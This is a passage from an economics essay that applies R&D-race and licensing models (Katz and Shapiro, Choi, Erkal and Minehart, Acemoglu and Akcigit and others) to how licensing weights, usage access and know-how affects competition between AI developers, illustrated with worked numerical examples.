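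Choi obtains this result with a model that leaves out the replacement effect. The licensed product becomes obsolete as soon as anyone develops the next one, so the licensee has no lasting income to protect. In Gallini's model, the licensee has income to protect but learns nothing useful for research. Most real licences probably provide both some income to protect and some knowledge useful for research.

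An illustration with both effects shows which one wins. A follower does research alone, at r = 1, and speed costs it kp² per unit of time. Its own invention would be worth B. The licence gives it a fallback value L, which it earns in full if it never invents anything and which the invention would replace. Know-how reduces k. The value of the follower's position, V, satisfies

V = L − kp² + p(B − V)

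and the effort rule is 2kp = B − V. Substituting the rule into the first equation gives V = L + kp². Putting this back into the rule gives kp² + 2kp = B − L, and therefore

p = √(1 + (B − L)/k) − 1

The follower's speed depends only on (B − L)/k, where B − L is the extra value of its own invention and k is the cost of research. The table uses B = 8. Total spending is the expected amount spent up to the invention, without discounting.

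| What the follower receives | L | k | Speed | Spending per unit of time | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Fallback value only | 3 | 1 | 1.45 | 2.10 | 1.45 |
| Fallback value and know-how | 3 | 0.5 | 2.32 | 2.68 | 1.16 |
| Know-how only | 0 | 0.5 | 3.12 | 4.88 | 1.56 |

A licence that provides only a fallback slows the follower by more than a quarter. If the same licence also halves the cost of research, the follower moves faster than it would with no licence, even though it spends a third less per unit of time.

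To find the break-even point, let know-how reduce the cost of research from k to k′. The follower speeds up if (B − L)/k′ is greater than B/k, which rearranges to

1 − k′/k > L/B

The left side is the fraction by which the follower's research costs fall, so the follower speeds up only if that fraction is larger than L/B, the fallback value as a share of the value of its own invention. In the table, L/B is 3/8, so know-how has to cut research costs by more than 37.5 percent.

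Spending has a much higher break-even point. With L = 3, research costs would have to fall by about 94 percent before the follower spent as much per unit of time as it did without a licence. If L is above 4, no reduction is large enough.

### What weakens the fallback

The fallback has little effect if the follower's own invention is very valuable. With B = 30 instead of 8, the same fallback of 3 reduces the follower's speed only from 4.57 to 4.29, and know-how that cuts costs by more than 10 percent reverses the slowdown. A follower that expects the next lead in AI to be worth many times its income from licensed models will behave much like this one.

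The fallback also matters less if the follower would keep some of the licensed income after succeeding. If it would keep half, it would lose only the other half, and the break-even point in the original example would fall from 37.5 percent to about 19 percent.

Fallback income may not last, either. Suppose B = 8, k = 1 and the licence brings in 3 per unit of time, but the income could end at any moment. If it lasts on average as long as the follower's research would take without a licence, the follower's speed is 1.69 while the income lasts, compared with 1.45 if the income were permanent. If it lasts on average only a tenth as long, the speed is 1.93, close to the speed of 2 without a licence. Licensing models that become outdated within months therefore does little to slow the follower's research, unless the licence also covers the models that replace them.

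A follower may also license a component of its own invention rather than an alternative to it. In Jiang and Shi's model, an entrant has a new core technology and can either develop a minor component or license it from the incumbent for a royalty. The royalty raises both firms' prices and softens competition between them. If the entrant's core technology can make its product much better than the incumbent's, the licence tends to raise the quality it chooses, because higher prices make the best version more profitable. If the technology can make the product only slightly better, the licence tends to lower the quality it chooses, because it no longer needs to stand out to avoid a price war. An AI developer that licenses a general model to handle routine requests inside its own ambitious product may therefore not reduce its own development effort at all.

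### Methods, weights and usage access

Research methods are the easiest case because they provide know-how and no fallback, so the follower speeds up. But it is hard to know whether the leader has handed over its best methods, and outdated ones would reduce the follower's costs by less. Choi cites a senior manager at the biotechnology company Genetics Institute, who said that the technology it licensed to outsiders was not its most advanced. Choi also cites a study that found British companies with radically new products preferred to license earlier generations of their expertise in India.

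A follower that licenses model weights has a fallback, because it can sell a service based on them. The leader cannot take the weights back, so the follower loses that income only if the model becomes obsolete. The follower can also use the weights for research by studying the model, adapting it and generating training data with it, although the weights don't reveal the methods and experiments that produced them. Whether a licence for weights slows a follower down depends on how much of this help it could already get from freely downloadable models.

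Usage access looks most like Gallini's licence, as long as the follower obeys terms that forbid distillation. Access is a better fallback if it automatically includes each new model, because the follower can then keep its products up to date without doing its own research. But a follower that expects the leader to cut off its access has reason to continue its own research.

The leader's model can be more than a fallback for the follower. If the follower uses it to write code and run experiments, it makes research cheaper, as know-how would, even if the follower never sees how the model works. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to this use of AI. Distillation has a similar effect because it gives the follower a cheaper way to build its own model.

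The break-even rule gives a rough idea of how useful the model would have to be. With a cost of kp², a tool that halves k lets researchers work about 41 percent faster on the same budget. In the original example, where the fallback is worth 3/8 of the follower's own invention, usage access speeds the follower up if it makes researchers more than about 26 percent faster. This gain is measured against the best tools the follower could use anyway, including its own models and any it can rent as an ordinary customer. If the leader's model is on general sale, a special licence to resell it adds to the follower's fallback without helping its research much, so the follower is more likely to slow down. Access to a model that no one else outside the leader can use could instead speed the follower up.

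## How the expectation of a future licence changes effort

A licence can affect a race before anyone signs it. Suppose two developers are level, and both expect whoever builds the next system to license it to the other. Losing is then less damaging, so each has less reason to hurry. But the winner will also collect a fee, which makes winning more valuable. Whether the race speeds up or slows down depends on how the firms will divide the gains.

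*R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) models two firms competing to develop an innovation that the loser may later license or copy. Each firm's stand-alone incentive is how much better off it is if it innovates than if nobody does, and its pre-emption incentive is how much better off it is if it innovates than if its rival does.

In the basic patent race the loser gets nothing, so both incentives equal the prize W. Now let S be what the loser receives, whether from a licence or by copying. The stand-alone incentive is still W, but the pre-emption incentive falls to W − S. In the running example, with both firms on the last step, the value of a firm's position becomes

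rV = −p² + p(W − V) + q(S − V)

The effort rule is still 2p = W − V. Since level firms choose the same speed, q equals p, and combining the two equations gives

3p² + 2rp = rW + p(W − S)

On the right-hand side, the discount rate r multiplies the stand-alone incentive, W, because an impatient firm wants the prize soon even if it has no rival. The rival's speed multiplies the pre-emption incentive, W − S, because a fast rival makes losing more likely. When r = 1 and the rival's speed is 3.59, the pre-emption incentive counts about 3.6 times as much as the stand-alone incentive. If the firms are perfectly patient (r = 0), only the pre-emption incentive matters.

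### How the fee divides the gains

As Katz and Ordover (1990) explain in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, the licence fee affects what both the winner and the loser get. Suppose a firm that keeps the innovation to itself earns 10 and its rival earns 0, but if both have it, each earns 6, perhaps because they serve different customers. Sharing then creates a joint gain of 2. With a fixed fee F, the winner receives 6 + F and the loser 6 − F. The winner won't accept a fee below 4, and the loser won't pay more than 6.

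The table shows the effect on speed, again only as an illustration.

| After the race | Winner receives | Loser receives | Speed of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 10 | 0 | 3.59 |
| Licence for a fee of 6 | 12 | 0 | 4.27 |
| Licence for a fee of 5 | 11 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Licence for a fee of 4 | 10 | 2 | 3.08 |
| Loser's 2 comes out of the winner's prize | 8 | 2 | 2.43 |

The same licence can make the firms 19 percent faster or 14 percent slower, depending on the fee. Their speed stays the same at a fee of about 4.88, which gives the winner 44 percent of the joint gain. The winner's share at that point would be exactly half if the firms were perfectly patient. Impatient firms also respond to the size of the prize, so the winner's share can fall a little below half before the race slows down.

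In the last row, the loser gains exactly what the winner loses, so sharing creates no joint gain. No winner would sign such a licence, but copying or a law that forces the winner to license can have the same effect. Distillation does this if the firm that distils takes customers from the original developer and pays it nothing. In this model, level firms that expect the loser to distil the winner's AI model slow down more than level firms that expect a paid licence worth the same to the loser.

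*Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) finds that bargaining power has a similar effect in a model where two firms choose when to launch a product in an uncertain market. If the innovator sets the fee, it charges the second firm everything that the licence saves in development costs. The licence then benefits only the innovator, so both firms hurry more to be first. Giving the second firm more bargaining power weakens this effect and eventually reverses it.

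An AI follower may have a fair amount of bargaining power, because it can often use a freely downloadable model or approach another leading developer instead. Katz and Ordover warn that firms with substitute technologies may undercut each other when they compete to license them. If AI developers expect this, they should expect low fees, which puts them nearer the row with a speed of 3.08 than the row with 4.27.

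Firms may also doubt that a licence will be available. If the firms in the example see only an even chance of a licence at a fee of 4, the loser can expect 1 on average, and each firm's speed is 3.33. Katz and Ordover explain that secret technology is hard to license because buyers can't judge it without seeing it, and once they have seen it they may not need to pay. This is a serious obstacle to selling AI research methods, but less of a problem for selling usage access, since a customer can test a model without learning how the developer built it.

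### Agreeing on the fee beforehand

A high expected licence fee can lead both firms to do the same research even when sharing it would be cheaper. Katz and Ordover consider two firms that each gain from an innovation whether or not the other has it. Suppose the innovation is worth 5 to each firm and costs 2 to develop. If one firm develops it and licenses it to the other, they save 2 in total. But a firm that waits for a licence may have to pay the full 5 and gain nothing, whereas it would gain 3 by doing its own research. Both firms therefore do the research. Waiting is better only if the firm can count on a fee below 2.

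The firms could avoid this by fixing the fee in advance. In the running example with a joint gain of 2, they would choose a fee of 2, below the 4 that a winner would insist on afterwards. The winner would then get 8 and the loser 4, and each firm's speed would fall to 2.00. Before the race, each firm's position would be worth 4.00, compared with 2.81 if the firms expected no licence and 3.84 if they expected one at a fee of 4.

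The extra 0.16 compared with a fee of 4 comes entirely from the firms racing less hard, since sharing brings the same joint gain at either fee. This is why Katz and Ordover are wary of joint research decisions by firms that sell similar products. Such decisions tend to reduce research if neither firm can easily use the other's results without permission, because each firm's success would hurt the other. They tend to increase research if results leak easily, because a firm deciding alone would ignore the benefit to its rival.

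An advance agreement must also bind the winner, because once the winner has the innovation, it would rather keep 10 than honour a deal that leaves it with 8.

### From a race to a waiting game

In the basic race, a firm speeds up when its rival does. This reverses when S is larger than V in the term q(S − V) of the value equation, because the firm would then gain from its rival finishing immediately. A faster rival improves the firm's position, so by the effort rule the firm slows down. Katz and Shapiro point out that conventional results about research competition may fail when the loser benefits from the innovation.

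In the running example with W = 10, the change comes at S = 5.37, which is also the value of a firm's position when it has no rival. Below that, the prospect of a licence for the loser slows both firms, but each still works faster than it would alone. At S = 10, each firm's speed is 1.52, compared with 2.32 for a firm alone. The two together still finish sooner than one firm would, because their combined speed is 3.05.

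Fixed costs can lead one firm to stop research altogether. With a fixed cost of 3 per unit of time and S = 10, one possible outcome is that one firm does all the research while the other waits. The researching firm's position is worth 4.52 and the waiting firm's is worth 7.33, so each would prefer the other to do the research.

In Billette de Villemeur and colleagues' model, firms wait if copying is cheap enough and otherwise race to be first. For two firms that compete on quantity and face a straight-line demand curve, the threshold under the paper's formula is a copying cost of 44 to 77 percent of the cost of innovating. The threshold is higher in markets that grow quickly and unpredictably.

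AI is a fast-growing, unpredictable market, and distillation can be much cheaper than developing an AI model from scratch. So, taken literally, the economic model predicts that AI developers would wait for each other, which they don't. One likely reason is that a firm in the economic model can copy a product as soon as its rival launches it, while AI followers need months to catch up. Jovanovic and Wang (2025), in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, find that innovators rely on such lead time to recover their investment when legal protection is ineffective. If Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, and this is typical of AI developers, the first firm to launch can earn much of the available revenue before a good copy appears.

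### Which firm makes the major advances

In their model of two unequal firms, Katz and Shapiro also find that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

In an invented example, the leader earns 6 from current technology and the follower earns 1. A minor improvement that both end up using raises these to 6.5 and 1.2. The leader gains 0.5 and the follower 0.2, so the leader has more reason to develop it. A major innovation that both end up using makes the old technology obsolete, and each firm then earns 5. The follower gains 4 and the leader loses 1, so only the follower has reason to develop it. The leader also has no reason to develop it first, since it earns 5 whichever firm innovates.

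If imitation is impossible, the leader has much more at stake. Suppose the leader would earn 12 by making the major innovation itself and 2 if the follower made it, while the follower would earn 9 by being first and 0 otherwise. The pre-emption incentive is 10 for the leader (12 − 2) and 9 for the follower (9 − 0), so the leader now has the stronger reason to be first.

This suggests that an AI leader that expects competitors to copy or license its next system quickly may choose modest improvements over a breakthrough that would devalue its current models. But the argument depends on the leader having profits to protect, and a developer whose models will be obsolete within months anyway has much less to lose.

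A follower may instead hope to sell its invention to the leader. In the model in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives* (Gans and Stern, 2000), a successful entrant licenses its innovation to the incumbent or lets the incumbent buy it, because a monopolist earns more than two competitors together. If legal protection is weak, the incumbent does its own research partly to strengthen its bargaining position. If it expects to pay a low fee, it does less research when the entrant does more, since buying the result is a good alternative. The entrant, however, always does more research when the incumbent does more.

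The hope of a sale can also change what a small firm works on. *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets* finds that this hope encourages incremental innovation, because a dominant firm will pay for improvements to its business. But technology transfer narrows the gap between dominant and small firms, which reduces the reward for a drastic innovation that would let the small firm take over the market.

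### Promising to share everything

Under a royalty-free cross-licensing agreement, firms promise in advance to share their results with each other for free. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, finds that such an agreement reduces innovation no matter how many firms sign it, even though sharing makes research more efficient.

In Katz's model, firms decide how much research to do to lower their production costs, then compete to sell their products. Suppose a firm earns 100 by lowering its own costs, but loses 40 when its competitor's costs fall by the same amount, because the competitor then cuts its prices. Research that achieves this reduction is worth 100 to the firm if only it uses the results, but 60 if both firms do. Each firm therefore does less research than it would if it kept its results to itself. Even counting the results it receives for free from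 its competitor, it ends up with less useful research than it would have done alone.

The effect is strongest when firms sell identical products and compete only on price. Customers then get the whole benefit of any shared cost reduction, so the firms have no reason to pay for research.

Sharing research costs can restore the incentive to do research. If the two firms split the cost of all research equally, the project in the example still earns the firm 60 but costs it only half as much. This is a better return than 100 at full cost, so the firm does more research than it would without any agreement. Royalty-free cross-licensing holds back research because firms share their results but each pays for its own work.

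Similarly, in the running example, if both firms earn 6 from the innovation and the winner must license it for free, the pre-emption incentive disappears and each firm's speed falls to 1.12. This result applies to sharing finished technology. Sharing intermediate results can also help both firms finish sooner, and Katz and Ordover conclude that the net effect of royalty-free cross-licensing on useful research could be positive or negative.

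### Protection that depends on the size of the lead

A government can influence these expectations by deciding when followers may use a leader's technology. In the model in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2012), the best policy gives more protection to leaders that are further ahead, even though a large gap discourages both firms and closing it would revive competition.

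The model starts with a race between two firms that can be at most two steps apart. Leaders earn more the further ahead they are. The leader's technology is protected for a random length of time, after which the follower copies it for free and draws level. If the government weakens protection equally for every lead, both firms do less research whatever their positions. But if it weakens protection only for leads of one step, a firm one step ahead does more research, because a second step will bring it better protection.

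The effort rule shows the same mechanism with simple numbers. Suppose a leader earns 4 per unit of time when it is one step ahead and 6 when it is two steps ahead, with r = 1 and a cost of speed of p². To keep the example short, the follower does no research of its own, and the leader's position is worth nothing once the follower draws level. The leader is now one step ahead and working on the second step:

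- If protection never ends, its speed is 0.73.
- If protection ends after one unit of time on average, whatever the lead, its speed is 0.45.
- If protection ends this quickly only for a one-step lead and never for a two-step lead, its speed is 1.46.

If protection is weak only for a one-step lead, that lead is worth 3.07 instead of 4.54, while a two-step lead is still worth 6. The leader therefore gains more by moving two steps ahead. But level firms would have less reason to pull ahead, because a one-step lead is worth less.

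In a longer race, stronger protection for a five-step lead also makes a four-step lead more valuable, because a firm four steps ahead needs only one more success to reach five. That makes a three-step lead more valuable, and so on. Protecting firms that are far ahead can therefore motivate firms that are only slightly ahead, which Acemoglu and Akcigit call the trickle-down effect.

Acemoglu and Akcigit then extend the model to a whole economy with many industries, where two firms compete in each industry and all firms hire from the same pool of workers. The best policy that varies protection with the size of the lead raises economic growth from 1.86 to 2.04 percent a year while using fewer research workers. Weakening protection equally for all leads reduces both growth and welfare.

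These growth figures come from a version of the model in which a follower's research can bring it level with the leader but can't improve on the best technology available. That assumption favours policies that move research workers to leaders. But Acemoglu and Akcigit get similar results when followers catch up gradually or can overtake the leader, although growth doesn't rise in every case.

The model's measure of welfare also doesn't include any danger from faster research, so someone who wants AI developers to slow down could draw a different lesson from it. Weakening protection for every lead slows the race, but requiring only developers with small leads to share their technology could make them work harder to extend those leads.

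### Forced and negotiated licences

When firms negotiate freely, the winner never ends up with less than it would have had without a licence. In the running example, the winner's payoff therefore stays between 10 and 12, and each firm's speed stays between 3.08 and 4.27. An authority that forces the winner to license can set a lower fee and slow the race further, or set the fee at 4.88 and leave the speed unchanged. The effect of a forced licence on research therefore depends heavily on the fee, which developers may have to guess.

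An authority can also require a licence that the firms would not agree to themselves. Suppose competition is so intense that each firm earns only 4 when both have the innovation. Together they earn 8, compared with 10 if the winner keeps the innovation to itself, so no fee suits both. If the law requires a licence, the winner earns at most 8, which it gets when the loser pays the highest fee it would accept. At that fee, each firm's speed is 2.91, compared with 3.59 without the law, and a lower fee slows both firms further.

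Acemoglu and Akcigit find that voluntary licensing can't reproduce the benefits of their best compulsory policy. This is probably partly because firms with equal technology compete away all their profits in the model, so a leader usually has little to gain from helping a follower catch up. The authority that sets a compulsory policy may also accept lower profits for two firms if the policy encourages leaders elsewhere to do more research, but the two firms have no reason to consider that.

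Acemoglu and Akcigit use Microsoft to show that competition policy may affect more than the company it targets. After the US Department of Justice began its antitrust case against Microsoft in 1998, research spending appeared to fall relative to the sector average at both Microsoft and ten other large research spenders, even though some of those ten stood to benefit from restrictions on Microsoft. The ten may have cut back because they expected similar treatment if they became dominant. But Acemoglu and Akcigit acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if smaller companies had instead started spending more.

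## When a leader gains by licensing, and on what terms

A leader and a follower can agree on a licence only if it raises their combined profit. For an unfinished research result, whether it does depends largely on how impatient the firms are and how much harder the licence makes them race. Once the technology is ready to sell, the two also compete for customers, and that competition can cost them more than the licence saves.

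### Minor and major innovations

*On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models two producers, one of which can license an innovation to the other for a fixed fee. In the model, the firms don't license major innovations, but equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones.

An invented example shows why. Two firms sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to produce. Both have the same cost per unit, the most any customer would pay is 12 above that cost, and each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1. If one firm finds a way to cut its cost by 3 and doesn't share it, it makes a profit of 36 and its rival makes 9. If it shares the method, each makes 25, which raises their combined profit from 45 to 50. Before any fee, sharing loses the leader 11 and gains the rival 16, so any fee between those amounts leaves both better off.

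Now suppose the innovation cuts costs by 9. Without a licence, the leader earns 100 and the follower earns 1, whereas with a licence each earns 49 before any fee. Total profit falls from 101 to 98, so no fixed fee can leave both firms better off. A licence lowers the follower's costs but also makes it a stronger competitor. When the innovation is large, the leader is already close to a monopoly, and the extra competition reduces total profit by more than the follower's lower costs raise it. In this example, licensing for a fixed fee can benefit both firms only if the innovation cuts costs by less than 8.

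This result also depends on the firms starting out equally efficient. Suppose the follower's costs are initially 2 higher than the leader's, and the licence covers only the latest improvement. The firms then share only improvements of up to about 1.3. If the initial difference is more than 2.4, they share none. An inefficient follower sells little, so the improvement saves it little, while the leader has more of the market to lose.

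Katz and Shapiro also find that if only one of the two firms would refuse to license the innovation, that firm will obtain it. If firm A would refuse and firm B would license, the two must earn more in total when A wins than when B wins, because otherwise A would license too. A therefore gains more from winning than B does, and will spend more to win.

### Sharing less as the product nears

Most research projects produce several intermediate results that a leader could license. In *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, Erkal and Minehart (2008) ask which of these it would share. In their model, a project has two equally difficult steps. A firm that stays in the race pays a fixed research cost c per unit of time and completes its current step at a fixed speed p. It can quit, but it can't work harder. Whenever one firm is ahead, it can offer the other a single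 completed step at a take-it-or-leave-it price. The leader therefore captures the whole gain from the deal, although the decision to share depends only on the total gain, not on how it is split.

The loser of this race can still finish later and sell a competing product. Let M be what a firm earns per unit of time while it is alone in the market, and D what each earns when both are in it. Suppose the leader has finished and the follower has one step to go. Without a licence, the leader earns M and the follower spends c. With one, they earn 2D between them. They share if

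D + c > M − D

*Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D* (Erkal and Minehart, 2014), the published version, names three effects that determine whether the leader gains by licensing. The left side contains the speed effect (the follower starts earning D sooner) and the duplication effect (the follower stops paying to rediscover what the leader already knows). The right side is the rivalry effect, which is the monopoly profit the leader gives up.

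An earlier licence has another advantage. If the leader has completed only the first step, sharing it gives the follower a chance to finish first, in which case a product reaches the market sooner and the pair starts earning monopoly profit sooner. When the firms don't expect to share the second step, they share the first if

β(M + c) + (1 − β)(2D − M + c) > 0, where β = ((p + r)/(2p + r))²

The weight β is roughly the chance that the follower overtakes the leader. It is exactly that chance (one in four) if the firms don't discount the future, and it rises as they become more impatient. The second bracket is the same gain or loss as on the last step. Since the first bracket is always positive, firms that would share the last step would also share the first, but not the other way round. If they expect to share the last step, neither has a monopoly to protect, so they lose nothing by sharing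 the first.

The table applies the model with p = 0.5, r = 0.2 and c = 5.

| Profit of each firm when both sell (D) | Profit of a firm selling alone (M) | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | shared | shared |
| 5 | 20 | shared | kept |
| 5 | 40 | kept | kept |
| 4 | 12 | kept | shared |

In the top three rows, the follower always stays in the race. Sharing breaks down first at the end, because a one-step lead gives the leader a better chance of winning as the finish approaches. Between equally fast firms, a leader one step ahead finishes first 62 percent of the time when it has five steps left and 75 percent when it has one left, and a leader that has finished has won. Erkal and Minehart prove this pattern of sharing for two and three steps and find it numerically for up to 20, though the longer calculations assume that the firms neither quit nor share later results.

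A wider gap also discourages sharing. In the three-step version, a leader may share when it is one step ahead but refuse when it is two steps ahead, because it then expects a longer monopoly.

The fee doesn't necessarily fall as the firms become less willing to share. When they share every step, impatient firms agree on a higher fee for the later result, because it leads to profits sooner. Patient firms may agree on a higher fee for the early result, because it gives the follower a chance to get ahead and collect a fee itself.

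Evidence from other industries gives this some support. Erkal and Minehart mention General Motors and Toyota, which worked together on fuel cells for more than six years and stopped in 2006 because they could no longer agree on how to share intellectual property. They also cite a study by Lerner and Merges of biotechnology alliances, most of which began at the earliest stages of research. Both facts have other possible explanations, such as young biotechnology companies' greater need for money. But if the model is right, an AI leader should be more willing to license exploratory findings than the methods behind its next release.

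### When the follower would quit

The last row of the table reverses the pattern. With D at 4 instead of 5, a follower two steps behind a finished leader gives up because the profit it could eventually earn no longer covers the cost of two more steps, while a follower with one step left continues.

If the leader has finished and the follower is one step behind, the two firms together are worth 40.0 with a licence and 38.6 without, so they share. But if the leader is one step ahead at the start, it does better to wait. If it keeps the first result to itself, it has an even chance of completing the second step before the follower completes the first. If it succeeds, the follower quits and the leader has a permanent monopoly worth 60. This prospect makes the two firms together worth 27.1 without a licence, compared with 25.0 with one.

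The threat of exit can also encourage licensing. A leader sometimes shares its first result to keep the follower in the race, because two laboratories are likely to reach the market sooner than one. Erkal and Minehart find that when the market has room for only one winner, the firms always share the first step, since they will never compete as sellers and both want an early finish.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that research speed is fixed. In Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, the licence made both firms work much harder, and the extra spending could outweigh the benefit of finishing early. Erkal and Minehart's firms can't speed up their research, so the model leaves out a major cost of licensing. Erkal and Minehart defend the assumption by pointing to mainframe computers, where specialised researchers were hard to hire. The assumption fits AI less well, because a developer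 can move computing power from serving customers to research within days.

A follower's research skill also affects whether it gets a licence. On the last step, the benefit of sharing includes the research costs the follower saves, so a leader is more willing to license a follower that does research inefficiently. On the first step, a leader may decline to license if the follower would find the second step much more expensive than the first, because a licence would start the follower on the second step sooner.

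### The boomerang problem

A follower may use licensed technology to develop something better. Choi calls this the "boomerang" effect and gives the example of Ampex, which introduced the first commercially viable videotape recorder in 1956 and licensed the technology widely. Sony was the first to sell home recorders to a mass market, and by the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated that market.

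Choi argues that the danger of being overtaken isn't enough to explain why a leader would refuse to license. If the next product is worth V and the licence gives the follower a probability θ of developing it first, the leader expects to lose θV and the follower expects to gain the same amount, so a high enough fee can compensate the leader. Since the licence also lowers the follower's production costs, the two firms together gain overall, and the leader should license its best technology.

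A court often can't tell which technology the leader has handed over, because much useful knowledge is hard to write down and a contract can't describe it exactly. Once the follower has paid a fixed fee, the leader would rather deliver its peripheral technology, which is good enough for production but doesn't help the follower invent the next product. A follower that expects this won't pay for the core technology.

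A royalty gives the leader a reason to deliver its core technology rather than its peripheral technology, because a follower with lower costs sells more units and so pays more in royalties. Suppose the follower sells in a separate market where the highest possible price is 20 and each extra unit lowers the price by 1. Its cost per unit is 4 with the core technology and 8 with the peripheral technology. The core technology also gives it an even chance of winning the next product, which is worth 20, so the leader expects to lose 10 by delivering it. At a royalty of 5 per unit, the leader collects 27.5 if it delivers the core technology and 17.5 if it doesn't. The extra 10 just offsets the expected loss.

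Royalties reduce what the two firms earn together, because they make the follower raise its price and sell less. In the example, the core technology would earn the pair 64 from the existing product with a fixed fee but only 57.75 with the royalty, which is still far more than the 36 they would earn with the peripheral technology. But if the next product is worth 60, the leader expects to lose 30, and no royalty on the existing product makes up for that, so the follower gets the older technology or nothing.

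This problem is worse when the follower is more capable. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi sets θ equal to the follower's research speed divided by the two firms' combined speed. A follower a third as fast as the leader wins a quarter of the time, and an equally fast one wins half the time. A leader therefore has the most reason to withhold its best methods from the followers that could do the most with them.

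### What a grant-back clause changes

A grant-back clause reduces what the leader loses if the follower overtakes it. Suppose that in the last example, if the follower develops the next product, the clause is worth 40 to the leader and leaves the follower with 20. The leader's expected loss drops from 30 to 10, so a royalty of 5 is again enough to make it deliver the core technology. Choi cites a finding that 43 percent of licensing agreements contain such clauses.

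Competition authorities worry that grant-backs weaken the follower's research. The effort rule implies that they do if they take away part of the follower's reward. If the follower in the example did research alone, with r = 1 and a cost of speed of p², reducing its reward from 60 to 20 would lower its speed from 6.81 to 3.58. But this comparison assumes that the follower would have received the core technology even without a grant-back. The follower couldn't join the race without that technology, so a grant-back can add a competitor, even if it makes that competitor slower.

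A license clause that lets the leader use the follower's improvements could remove most of the follower's reason to invent them if the leader can offer them to the same customers. It does little to discourage the follower if the leader can use them only in an unrelated market.

### Fixed fees and royalties

Royalties are more common in practice than the theory of fixed fees suggests. In one survey that Choi cites, 39 percent of licences used only a royalty, 46 percent combined a royalty with a fixed fee, and 13 percent used only a fixed fee.

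A royalty can also make licensing possible between direct competitors when a fixed fee can't. In the first example of this section, the firms couldn't agree on a fixed fee for an innovation that cut unit costs by 9. If the leader instead charges a royalty of 9 per unit, the follower's cost, including the royalty, is the same as before, so it still sells one unit and the leader's sales don't suffer. The leader collects 9, and the firms' combined profit rises from 101 to 110. A slightly lower royalty leaves both firms better off. Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms don't license major innovations therefore applies only where the leader can't charge by the unit.

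A royalty also leaves the follower with less profit to fall back on than a fixed fee would. If the royalty takes nearly all the saving from the licensed technology, the follower earns about the same as before, so the licence hardly slows its research.

AI developers already charge for usage access by the amount of text a model processes, which works like a royalty. The leader runs the model itself, so it can count every use, and it earns more if the model is good enough to attract customers. Charging by use is harder when the follower runs the weights on its own machines. It is harder still for know-how, because nobody can measure how much a method the leader explained contributed to a later model. A leader that sells know-how probably has to ask for a fixed fee, shares in the follower, or a promise about how the follower will behave.

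### Waiting for a rival to lose heart

A leader must also choose when to license. In *Strategic Licensing with Retail Competition* (Kayı and Roig, 2026), two developers look for the same cost-saving technology without knowing whether it is possible. Each can license it only to its own retailer, not to the rival developer. But the rival sees the licence and learns that the technology works.

If neither developer announces anything, each becomes more pessimistic that the technology is possible. Suppose both start out thinking there is an even chance that it is, and that if so, each would need a year on average to find it. After a year without success, a developer that expects its rival to immediately license any discovery puts the chance at 12 percent, because two searches seem to have failed. If it thinks the rival might be hiding a success, it learns only from its own failure and puts the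 chance at 27 percent. In both cases it eventually gives up.

A developer that has succeeded can therefore keep quiet about its success until its rival quits and then license without competition, but it earns no fees while it waits. Suppose a licence brings in 10 a year while only one retailer has the technology and 4 a year once both do, the discount rate is 10 percent, and the rival would need two years on average to succeed. Licensing immediately is then worth 50, and waiting is worth more only if the rival will give up within about 2.3 years.

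This produces the paper's "license-wait-license" pattern. A developer that succeeds early licenses at once, because its rival is still hopeful and would take a long time to give up. One that succeeds later stays silent until the rival gives up. Once the rival has given up, the developer has no reason to stay silent and licenses immediately. If the retailers' products compete closely enough, even a developer that succeeds early waits. If the products strongly complement each other, a second licence makes the first more valuable, so the developer licenses at once to encourage its rival.

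Kim and Poggi's firms also hide their discoveries, but they do so to keep the rival searching for a technology they already have, whereas Kayı and Roig's developers want the rival to stop searching. AI developers might stay silent about a particular method for either reason. Silence is unlikely to make a follower leave the race altogether, because competitors' products already show that better models are possible, and staff who change jobs can reveal which approaches work.

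### Open release as a free licence

Publishing a model's weights licenses them to everyone for free, so the leader must gain in some other way. Jansen (2023), in *Share to Scare*, considers two competitors in a market without intellectual property rights, where copying is free. Sharing can signal that a firm has strong technology, but it also lets the competitor copy that technology. Usually, at most one of the two firms chooses to share.

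Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model the choice for AI developers that care about their position in the race. Each developer's payoff is its own progress minus the progress of its best rival:

payoff = own position − position of best rival

Opening a model helps its developer by bringing outside contributions, a better reputation and easier recruitment. It also helps rivals, who can learn from the model and build on it. The developer gains if its own position improves more than that of its best rival, which may be a different company after the release.

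Suppose three developers are at positions 10, 9 and 5, and opening a model moves its developer up by 1. If the leader's model would also move the second developer up by 2, opening it would cut the leader's advantage from 1 to 0, so the leader stays closed. The leader has little to learn from the third developer's model. If that model would move the leader up by only 0.2, opening it would narrow the gap between them from 5 to 4.2. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that when everyone else is closed, trailing developers have the most reason to open.

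The same payoff can explain why a leader might release an older model. If the second developer already has an equally good model, it learns nothing from the release, which helps only developers further back. The leader keeps its advantage and gains whatever outsiders contribute.

It also affects which paid licences are possible. With only two developers, one's payoff is always the negative of the other's, so helping the follower creates no joint gain, and no fee could suit both if they valued it in the same terms. With three developers, the leader could still sell to the one in last place. Moving that developer from 5 to 8 reduces its deficit from 5 to 2 and leaves the leader's advantage over the second developer unchanged. Leaders that care more about position than profit should therefore prefer to license developers that are far behind, whereas in Erkal and Minehart's model a wider gap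 makes a deal less likely.

Mladenovic and colleagues assume that each release brings a fixed benefit, and leave out sales. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes customers. In that paper, a leading developer licenses an AI model to a company that adapts it for an application. The developer chooses both the price and how open to make the model. A more open model is easier to adapt, so the company uses it more, but openness also helps a new developer that arrives in the next period.

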